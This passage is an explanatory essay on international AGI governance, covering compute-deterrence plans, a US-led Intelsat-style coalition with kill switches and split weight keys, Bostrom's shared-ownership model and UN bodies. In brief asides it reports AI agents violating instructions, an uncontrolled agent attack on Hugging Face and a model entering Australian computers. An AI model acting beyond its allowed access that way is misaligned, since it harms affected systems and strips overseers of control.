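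Plan A tries to make the threat credible between China and the United States. Each country builds its new data centres where its rival can reach them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, and the chips need regular permission from the rival to keep working. If the deal collapses, both sides lose the new computing power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a forum post, objects that states will hesitate to sign when a failed negotiation could destroy a growing part of their economies. The post also criticises Plan A for having no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. The draft treaty has one in Article XI.

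Tom Davidson develops the objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes runaway self-improvement about five times as fast. A process that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If the United States cheated, China would have perhaps days to notice and destroy American data centres, knowing that it would lose its own as well. Davidson doubts that China would carry out the attack.

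One fix Davidson suggests is to let AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, but that would break the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described in November. His more practical suggestion is that governments cap hardware first and let capabilities grow slowly through better software, which is close to what Wenger proposes. They could always build more data centres later, whereas destroying valuable ones would be very hard. But better software can leak to secret projects, and the models it produces may be harder to understand.

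### The Baruch Plan

An earlier attempt to put a dangerous new technology under international control began in June 1946, when the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. Violators would be punished swiftly, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system was working.

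Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a treaty that would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and controls to follow. He also refused to give up the veto. Under Baruch's plan the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. On 30 December, five days after the first Soviet reactor started up, the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, and the talks had broken down by 1948.

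Scher and colleagues' draft avoids the dispute over the veto by letting the United States and China keep theirs. That makes it easier for both to sign, but if either cheats, it can block the council from acting, and the other's main remedy is to leave the treaty and resume racing. The draft also has part of the timing problem, because American labs could keep running their best models while China could not train anything to match them. Scher and colleagues nevertheless list the loss of the American lead among the draft's drawbacks.

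Plan A offers China much more. American labs would publish their algorithms, and the United States' share of the world's computing power would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. Astral Codex Ten expects China to accept because it is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. But Davidson worries that China would be in a much stronger position to win if the deal then broke down. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%.

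## A project or company owned by many countries

A treaty can delay AGI without settling who will own it once somebody builds it. Several proposals address ownership in advance. Some would have governments build AGI together, while another would let private companies keep building it and have investors and governments worldwide buy their shares. Either approach would spread the profits more widely, but spreading control is much harder.

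### A coalition led by the United States

In *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, proposes that a group of democracies build AGI through an organisation called Intelsat for AGI. He took the name from Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites. He expects many of his details to be wrong, but wants a worked-out plan to be ready in case political opinion suddenly changes.

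Nine countries would found the project. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is too, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more willing to join. Any other country, including China and Taiwan, could buy shares later. So could companies worth more than $1 trillion, but they would get no vote.

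The project would hire one or more existing labs, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would speed up AI at first. MacAskill accepts this because a project far ahead of its rivals could pause for months at the most dangerous point, when it would also have AI systems that could do safety research. As with a single American project, this works only if the project uses its lead to pause.

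An appendix drafts the plan as a treaty in plain English. Members promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approves. They must also let the project check that the model isn't learning to automate AI research. The limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, because it is meant to keep everyone else behind the project, not to stop development. The project can change the limit as algorithms improve.

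The treaty requires the finished AGI to be safe, secure and beneficial. "Secure" means that nobody can steal the model, even through a state cyberattack, or realistically make it unsafe by altering it. No lab meets that standard today, and a project with data centres in several countries would have more places to defend.

Countries that stay outside the project remain "in good standing" if they verifiably keep to the limit and don't attack members. They can then buy access to the project's models, trade in AI products and receive a small share of the profits. Members also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. A country that breaks the limit loses all AI-related trade. This penalty would be severe for a country that imports its AI but much milder for China, which has its own frontier models and is the country most likely to break the limit.

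### Votes, keys and kill switches

The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders a combined 15%. The project would reserve 10% for countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States would decide most questions alone.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These decisions include which lab gets the contract, what limits to put on the AI's values, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and whether a country is in good standing. The main text of the proposal also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which would be six of the nine, but the draft treaty omits this condition.

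Shares that companies buy carry no vote, and shares the project hasn't yet sold presumably don't either. Before any of the 23% is sold, the United States would therefore have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, slightly more than the two-thirds it needs to choose the lab and write the AI's rules without allies. If every share carried a vote, it would need almost 15 more percentage points, and the other founders have exactly 15 in total. If the founders' condition were restored, any four founders could stop the United States.

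The plan also includes physical checks, in case the United States tries to take over the project once it has AGI. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut all of them down. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the proposal, concedes that the United States might not accept this. A milder alternative would give each founder a share of the chips and the power to destroy only that share.

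The project would also encrypt the model weights using a method called Shamir's secret sharing, so that nobody could unlock them without six of the nine founders. Two points fix a straight line, but a line through only one known point could cross the vertical axis at any height. Similarly, it takes six points to fix a curve of the fifth degree. The key would be the height at which such a curve crosses the axis, and each founder would hold one point on the curve. Any six founders could then work out the key, but any five would learn nothing about it. This protects the stored weights well, but chips have to decrypt a model to run it, so the United States could try to copy one that was already running in an American data centre.

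### How the coalition compares

Forethought compares the coalition with three alternatives.

| Alternative | Where the coalition is better | Where it is worse |
|---|---|---|
| A US-only project | It limits any one country's power, has more legitimacy, is likelier to share benefits by formal agreement and may have a longer lead | More bureaucracy could mean mistakes or falling behind, and more participants could leak secrets |
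| Private companies under regulation | A monopoly could race less, and governments could improve security | Power is more concentrated, and there may be less innovation |
| A UN-led project | It is more feasible, concedes less to authoritarian states and avoids deadlock in the Security Council | It has less legitimacy and is less likely to include China, which could mean racing or war |

MacAskill tentatively prefers the coalition to all three, largely because it would make an AI-enabled dictatorship less likely than an American project would. He argues that each member would fear the others and insist on safeguards. He also argues that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. If each of nine leaders had an independent one-in-ten chance of wanting absolute power, the chance that five or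 more did would be less than one in a thousand.

This argument would be strong if the nine leaders had equal votes, but the US would hold 52% of the shares, so the median vote would always be American. For ordinary decisions, the coalition would be only as safe as the US government. Further protection would come from the founders' condition and the kill switches, which the US has the most reason to refuse.

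MacAskill's main worries are that nobody has governed anything this way before, that a coalition could make slow, poor decisions, and that well-regulated private companies might concentrate power less. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, and now puts more weight on the possibility that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly. The second looks less likely after July's attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

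He also admits that nine rich countries would badly underrepresent humanity, but he argues that no such plan can succeed without the United States, and that the United States would not accept less influence than this one gives it.

### Intelsat's first voting rules

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat began. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global satellite system with other countries. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement in August 1964. Each member paid for the satellites according to its expected share of their use, estimated from long-distance telephone traffic, and got the same share of the votes. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build it.

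The United States started with a 61% share, according to the member list in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2%. New members could take at most 17% of the total, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%.

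Ordinary business needed only a simple majority, so the Americans could decide it alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellite, needed 12.5 more votes than the largest member had. For some of these, the extra votes required fell to 8.5 after 60 days without a decision. The table shows a vote on which satellites to use for global coverage, with the original shares.

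| In favour | Votes | First 60 days (73.5 needed) | After 60 days (69.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61 | Fails | Fails |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | Fails | Fails |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39 | Fails | Fails |

The United States could block any decision but could not make an important one alone. No single ally had enough votes to make up the difference, and even Britain was a tenth of a point short. The Europeans together had 30.5 votes, so they could delay the choice for 60 days by voting as a bloc. After that, the three members from outside Europe could side with the Americans and outvote them. In practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, but its members knew how a vote would turn out.

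The proposed AGI coalition would give the allies less power than the 1964 rules did, judging by votes alone. The United States always needed another member's support for important decisions under those rules, but might not need any under the draft AGI treaty.

### The renegotiation of 1969–71

The Europeans accepted American dominance in 1964 because it was temporary. American officials preparing for a meeting in Rome that February wrote that their bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years", when only the United States could launch communications satellites. They expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting COMSAT run the interim one. *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, the State Department volume that contains the paper, also shows that the Europeans improved their position by insisting on negotiating together,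 although COMSAT preferred to bargain with each country separately.

Countries began negotiating the permanent agreement in 1969, and it took effect in 1973. COMSAT had to give up management of the system by 1979. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) barred any board member from casting more than 40% of the votes, however much its country used the satellites. Every country had one vote in a separate assembly.

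The new rules also removed the American veto. The board could pass an important decision either with two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or with the support of all but three governors, however few votes they had. With 40% of the votes, the United States could prevent a two-thirds majority, but the other governors could still overrule it the second way unless at least three of them took its side.

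Intelsat did what its founders had hoped. Its satellites covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and it kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small.

By the 1980s private companies could compete with Intelsat, and in 1984 President Reagan decided that more competition was in the national interest. The newcomers complained that Intelsat had unfair advantages because it belonged to governments and to the telephone companies that the newcomers wanted as customers. Intelsat's managers thought privatisation would let them make decisions faster. Intelsat transferred its satellites and finances to a private company in July 2001, according to *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the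 GAO.

### Why the United States would share control

The United States did not need partners to build a satellite network in the 1960s. Forethought points out that COMSAT easily raised $200 million from investors and had ordered its first satellite before the interim agreement. But a network that Washington imposed on the world would have been poor propaganda against the Soviet Union, and one that AT&T built for profit would probably have neglected poor countries. The network also needed foreign governments' permission for ground stations on their territory. American leaders therefore committed to a shared system before any ally pressed them to.

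The allies have more to offer this time. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that the producers of advanced chips can't yet replace. Partners could also help pay for training runs, the largest of which Forethought expects to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A joint project might attract foreign researchers who would not help the United States dominate their own countries, and Americans who distrust their president.

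MacAskill also says the allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work for American projects, or build a rival, as European countries did when they founded Airbus to compete with Boeing. He accepts that most of this is far outside what governments would consider today, but thinks that would change if they believed superintelligence was close, because a country that expects to lose all its power will take risks it would otherwise avoid.

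However, the allies' threats will lose their force once American data centres hold enough chips to build AGI, because a Dutch embargo would then come too late. The United States also has most of what the coalition would offer it, since American companies already own the leading labs and private investors are paying for them. The June order against Claude Fable showed that the government can already decide who uses their models. Washington would have to be much more worried about China, or about AI itself, before it gave eight other governments the power to turn off its data centres.

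The timing of the Intelsat bargain is also hard to repeat. In 1964 the Americans promised to give up influence they expected to lose anyway as other countries caught up. A country that builds AGI first may instead pull further ahead. MacAskill's treaty would set a deadline for a permanent agreement of five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. By then the allies could have much less bargaining power than the Europeans had in 1969. They would do better to insist on their safeguards at the start, while the United States still needs their equipment.

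The advantage of starting with a small group does carry over from the precedent. The interim agreement took only two years to negotiate, partly because the Americans kept the talks small and refused to wait for the Soviet Union. A project that began with nine countries might be ready in time to matter, but it is hard to imagine that one that began with 190 would be.

### A CERN for AI

Politicians and researchers use "CERN for AI" to mean two very different things. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, dates from a convention that twelve countries signed in 1953. Members contribute according to their national income, but each has one vote on the council. The convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results. CERN has never had a monopoly on particle physics research. Fermilab, near Chicago, competed with it for decades and discovered the top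 quark in 1995.

A laboratory of this kind would give scientists and smaller companies computing power they could not afford alone. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, meant something like this in February 2025 when she compared a €20 billion plan for large European data centres to a CERN for AI. Such a laboratory could do useful safety research, but it would not slow the frontier labs, and if it built competitive models, it would add another developer to the race.

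In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed giving a multinational consortium a monopoly on developing advanced AI, with its members enforcing a moratorium on everyone else. Like CERN, the consortium would have many owners, but it would have to be highly secretive, whereas CERN is open. It would also need a treaty at least as hard to enforce as a cap on computing power, since a secret project outside the consortium would violate the treaty just as it would violate a halt.

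The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that a CERN for AI could protect its secrets with staff from around the world, or keep up with private companies. He also points out that founding one would not remove anyone's reason to run their own project. Funding is another problem, since CERN's budget is just over a billion Swiss francs a year, around a thousandth of the trillion dollars that MacAskill expects a single training run to cost.

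### Selling AGI to the world's investors

Bostrom would rather leave AGI to companies and let the whole world invest in them. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies build AGI under the laws of their host country, most likely the United States. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments, including America's rivals, can buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for each country. The host government can still regulate the companies and block unsafe models, but it promises not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell.

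He argues that this could start immediately because it is a more complete version of what already exists. Anthropic has since moved closer to it by selling shares to the public. Courts and investors have long experience with property rights, which he thinks may hold up better under pressure than a new institution that governments create for AGI. If powerful people in many countries own part of a company, they also have a reason to oppose seizing or sabotaging it.

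Bostrom suggests placing some data centres and model weights abroad to make the host's promises credible. Foreign governments could also hold keys that keep the American data centres running. Shutting the centres down would take a group of, say, two-thirds of the key holders, so no single country could do it alone. The US government might object to this as much as to MacAskill's kill switches.

Bostrom argues that his model is fairer than an American national project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, shared a national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. Both figures are extremely high, and a person with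 no savings gets nothing directly in either case. Pension funds, charities and governments could invest on behalf of people too poor to buy shares.

Shared ownership could also weaken labs' incentive to race. In the first section's example, a lab that races against a careful rival gets 7 and the rival gets 3. If the owners of each lab also held a quarter of the other, the racing lab's owners would get ¾ × 7 + ¼ × 3 = 6. They would get the same amount if both labs were careful, so they would gain nothing by racing.

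This only works if the owners make the decisions. Bostrom's illustration has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Suppose the founders hold 1% of the shares, all in the highest class, and the public holds the rest in the lowest. The founders then have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be spread widely too, but founders who have control are unlikely to sell it.

A foreign shareholder also has no right to use what the company makes. An investor in London who owned part of Anthropic in June lost access to Fable along with everyone else. Bostrom acknowledges that the host government might restrict AGI exports and that China would therefore probably keep its own projects. He claims only that foreign investment would make rivals somewhat less desperate than if an American government project shut them out completely.

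Critics object that competition would still push the companies to take risks. Bostrom is neutral on whether there should be one company or several, and with several the race would continue much as it does now. A single company could slow down more easily, but the government would have to suppress its competitors or let it buy them. Bostrom replies that his model at least provides two chances to stop a dangerous project, because both the company and the government must approve it, while a government project needs only the government's approval. This is an advantage when the company and the government disagree, but much less of one when both are afraid of losing to China.

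Another complaint is that the model rewards the people who started the race. Founders and early investors bought their shares cheaply, while the public would pay a price that already reflects much of the expected success. Bostrom has answered that society should be reluctant to confiscate what people earned under the existing rules, but that governments could tax the largest fortunes more, for instance by adding 10% on gains above a trillion dollars. Taxes close to 100%, however, would amount to the confiscation his model is meant to prevent.

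Some critics also doubt that foreigners would trust any promise from the current US government. Bostrom has pointed to continued demand for American assets as evidence that investors still trust the country's property law. But investors have mostly relied on that law to protect bonds and shares in ordinary companies, rather than shares in a company that could decide the outcome of a war.

The model is of little use to anyone who thinks AGI development needs a long halt, since shareholders would lose money throughout. Bostrom doesn't try to settle whether AGI should be built, and he thinks researchers are more likely to align AI than governments are to stop it. He intends the model only for the years before superintelligence, after which people could choose something better. But by then the company would probably be the richest in history, and its shareholders would have a strong reason to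 keep the model in place.

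## What the United Nations is doing and can do

Most countries have no frontier lab and can't afford a large stake in one. But each has a vote at the United Nations, and they have used those votes to create a scientific panel and an annual conference on AI. Neither can inspect a lab, limit a training run or compel a member state to do anything. Other parts of the UN can impose duties on states, but the United States and China can block or opt out of them.

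### From a report to two new bodies

In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked a temporary group of experts how countries should cooperate on AI. The group published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, most of them developing ones, took part in none. Only seven countries took part in all of them.

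The group proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building skills, a framework for sharing data, a global fund and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. It also considered an agency with power to monitor and enforce rules, like the "IAEA for AI" that many others have proposed. It did not recommend one at that stage, but thought one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious.

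The General Assembly took up the first two ideas that same month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. Member states then spent eleven months settling the details of the two bodies. They adopted the terms by consensus in August 2025 in a General Assembly resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
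|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise existing research in one report a year, with shorter briefs when needed | Meet for up to two days a year to compare policies and discuss cooperation |
| Members | 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity | All UN member states, joined by companies, academics and civil society |
| Appointment | The Assembly appoints experts whom the secretary-general recommends | The Assembly's president picks two co-chairs each year |
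| Money | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | The same |
| Powers | None, and its reports may not prescribe policy | None, though the co-chairs write a summary |

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. Each country may have at most two members, and only the United States, China and Germany have two. The members elected Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) coordinates the staff. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund have donated so far, but the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, have not.

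The resolution confines both bodies to civilian AI, so they cannot address autonomous weapons or how far humans must control military decisions. The Assembly can decide whether to keep the bodies when it reviews the Compact, which Oweke, in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, expects between October 2027 and August 2028. It could close them or use the review to start negotiating a binding agreement.

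### The panel's first report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its findings on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. The panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument in use, from company codes to laws, but little evidence about whether any of them work. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model.

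The panel also described a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The panel's own timetable illustrates this. Within weeks of the report's publication, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which was much stronger evidence about uncontrolled agents than the laboratory studies the panel had to rely on. The panel can issue a brief on such an event, but its next annual report is for the May 2027 dialogue. The panel cites research finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, agents will handle tasks roughly three to six times as long by the time governments next meet to discuss the panel's findings.

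The panel is limited by its powers as well as its speed, because it reviews existing research and can't demand data from a lab. If a company keeps its most informative results secret, as Anthropic did with much of the evidence behind METR's November report, the panel won't be able to use them. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which covers many of the same topics and has advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations.

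The panel's main advantage is that it reports to every government at once. A small country's ministry can cite it without having to trust an American or Chinese company or government. The panel has already called a UN-based platform for talks between labs, states and scientists "one promising option", although the United States rejects a UN role in governing AI.

### Two days in Geneva

The first dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres called for a global system to govern AI and proposed a pledge on child safety. He also wanted data centres to run entirely on renewable energy by 2030 and developing countries to have guaranteed access.

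The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit, so closing them requires sustained investment.
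- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of a system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Hardly anyone would object to these points, which is presumably why there was agreement on them. None of them commits a country to anything or addresses how fast frontier AI should advance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants in a later expert discussion thought the meeting was the first real chance for developing countries to shape global AI governance, while others found it abstract.

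Organisers received over 1,500 written submissions in the consultations before the meeting, and governments were the only kind of participant to rank capacity-building first. Most of the others put safety first. If the UN decided AI policy by majority vote, it might well choose to spread AI faster rather than slow it down. This is a reasonable preference for a country that has so far gained little from AI, but it means people who want a slowdown can't assume a more inclusive forum would support one.

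### Four positions

The United States let the resolution pass by consensus in August 2025 but demanded a vote when the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026. Its delegate called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links to state institutions. In Geneva, White House adviser Katie Strickland spoke for the United States and stressed AI adoption and economic growth.

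China supports both bodies and urged the panel to make capacity-building a core issue. It is also creating its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries met in Shanghai, its likely headquarters, to sign the agreement establishing it. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation and build their own AI. Tanner and colleagues quote anonymous experts who thought it was mostly for show, noting that it had no Western members, few African ones and no clear commitments. These experts also thought China had done more for other countries' AI by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

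The United States also has a group, Pax Silica, whose 24 signatories aim to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Many of them want assurances that they will keep their access to American models after the June order against Claude Fable. Both groups overlap with the UN's work on access, and each has the backing of a leading AI power. A developing country that wants chips or models soon may get them faster from the United States or China than from a UN process, though probably with conditions attached.

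The European Union has consistently put the panel's scientific independence first, and in Geneva it warned against a race to the bottom. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU, said the consensus showed that the UN was still relevant to fast-moving technology (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). At the same meeting, the Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries that often speaks jointly with China, demanded full inclusion in shaping AI governance and said its flexibility in the negotiations did not mean it had given up on capacity-building. The South Centre, a research body set up by developing countries, asks in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress", which the dialogue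 has no power to provide.

### Which parts of the UN can bind a state

The United Nations describes neither new body as a regulator. The General Assembly can't make either body a regulator by resolution, because its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. It can, however, start negotiations on a treaty and open it for signature.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and a majority can't force the others to join. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 by 158 votes to 3, but it is still not in force because 44 named countries must ratify it first, and some, including the United States and China, haven't. An AI treaty could take effect without the countries that build frontier AI, but it wouldn't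 bind them. It could instead wait for them to ratify, perhaps indefinitely. Ratification by the United States would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

Negotiations also take time, even when they go well. The Assembly opened talks on a climate convention in December 1990, and the convention took effect in March 1994, which is fast for a global treaty. If the Assembly opened talks on AI in October 2027 and they moved as quickly, the treaty would take effect in January 2031. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research, as of July, was two years earlier.

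The Security Council is much faster and more powerful. If it finds a threat to peace, it can impose sanctions, authorise force and order every member state to act. After the Gulf War of 1991 it sent inspectors into Iraq with far greater powers than the IAEA had there before the war, though Iraq accepted them only after a military defeat. A decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members, which include the United States and China. Because these two countries lead AI development and can veto restrictions on themselves, the Council could restrict it in nearly any country except them. The Council has held several debates on AI, including one in September 2025, but has not ordered any action.

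The Security Council could still be useful where the United States and China agree. In 2004 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. A similar resolution might require every country to protect the weights of dangerous models or to stop criminals from using AI to make pathogens. Neither the United States nor China would lose much by voting for it. But Resolution 1540 relies mostly on countries to report on themselves, and many were slow to do so, so a version for AI would need better checks.

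Some specialised agencies use a third method, in which rules bind every member that doesn't reject them within a fixed period. The World Health Organization's assembly can adopt health regulations this way. Governments don't have to ratify each change, which would help with a technology that changes as quickly as AI. But members can easily opt out, as the United States did in 2025 when it rejected the latest amendments. An AI agency with the same power would also need a founding treaty, so the method could speed up only the rules adopted after that treaty.

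### What the IPCC changed

The model for the AI panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to review published research for the IPCC, which does none of its own, and governments then approve the summary line by line. France and Canada first proposed an AI version in 2018, but it became a looser partnership of governments and experts, according to *International AI Institutions*.

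The IPCC's reports have repeatedly come shortly before major agreements. Governments negotiated the climate convention after the first report, in 1990, the Kyoto Protocol after the second and the Paris Agreement after the fifth. A special report in 2018 found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050, and many countries then adopted that year as a target. Public pressure and cheaper renewable energy also contributed to these outcomes, but the IPCC gave negotiators an account of the problem that governments had approved line by line and so couldn't easily dismiss later.

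It did not make countries act on what they had agreed. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about two-thirds between 1990 and 2024. The US Senate never ratified Kyoto, and in January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would leave both the climate convention and the IPCC.

Better evidence might change more in AI than in climate policy. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and gets only a small part of the benefit, and learning that warming is worse than expected does little to change that. In a race between two labs, each lab bears the downside of its own decision to race. The panel has no power to enforce a rule, but if it could convince Washington and Beijing that this downside was large enough, it would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does.

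The science is still immature. The panel lists how far AI helps people make biological weapons among its open questions. Critics cited in *International AI Institutions* point out that almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC, and that researchers have less access to data on digital technology than on the climate. The American government also voted against the panel, so it is unlikely to accept unwelcome findings from it.

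The IPCC's process is also far too slow to copy exactly. Its sixth assessment ran from 2015 to 2023, and even the special report of 2018 took nearly three years. AI changes too much over such periods. Seven years before the AI panel's first report, one of the best language models was OpenAI's GPT-2, which struggled to stay on topic for a page. The AI panel produced its report in four months partly because no government had to approve it, but this also means that no government has endorsed the findings. This is one form of the trade-off between political legitimacy and scientific credibility that the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* considers central to the panel's success. Independence is probably the better choice here, since the report would be out of date by the time governments had agreed on every line.

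### Whether the UN should lead

Supporters of a UN lead base their case mainly on legitimacy. Oweke, who represented the Group of 77 in negotiations on AI, writes that many developing countries are already struggling to change tax and debt rules they did not write, and want to avoid the same situation with AI. These countries also bear AI's risks, since a runaway agent or an engineered virus could reach them as easily as anyone else.

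The UN's near-universal membership also has practical uses. Chip controls fail if smugglers can go through a country that has not agreed to them. The planned incident channel between the United States and China would not warn Australia if an American model entered Australian computers again, but a UN channel could include every country. A UN body would also be the natural place to agree on common definitions, such as what counts as a serious incident.

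The strongest argument against a UN lead is that the UN is slow. The first dialogue came 22 months after the Compact, lasted two days and was meant to produce only a summary. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the Assembly, answered such criticism by saying that the UN is "always the sum of 193 member states". The UN also has nobody who could test a frontier model, and would have to hire experts whom the labs pay far more or rely on national institutes and groups such as METR. The example of the IAEA suggests that the UN could build a capable inspectorate, but only over decades. The veto is a weaker objection than it looks, because the United States and China could just as easily refuse to cooperate with any other body.

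The UN may therefore be more useful for extending an agreement than for writing one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, began as identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented to an eighteen-nation disarmament conference in August 1967. The General Assembly endorsed a revised text the following June by 95 votes to 4. Most countries eventually joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three built nuclear weapons. The countries without nuclear weapons obtained help with peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Countries without a frontier AI lab could ask for similar terms before agreeing to limits on AI drafted by the United States and China.

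## Ways to share the benefits with countries that do not build AI

A country without a frontier lab has little reason to agree to limits that others wrote unless it gets something in return. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three things it could get: money, access to finished models, and the means to build and adapt AI, such as chips, data and trained people.

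Money is the most flexible benefit to share, since a government can spend it on AI or on malaria nets. Giving access to a model costs the provider less, because it has already paid to train the model, and the provider can monitor how people use it. Chips and training for people do the most for a country that wants its own AI industry, but neither achieves much alone. A country needs engineers to use the chips, and in 2022 only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there. Poor internet access is another obstacle. About a third of the world's people have no reliable connection, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

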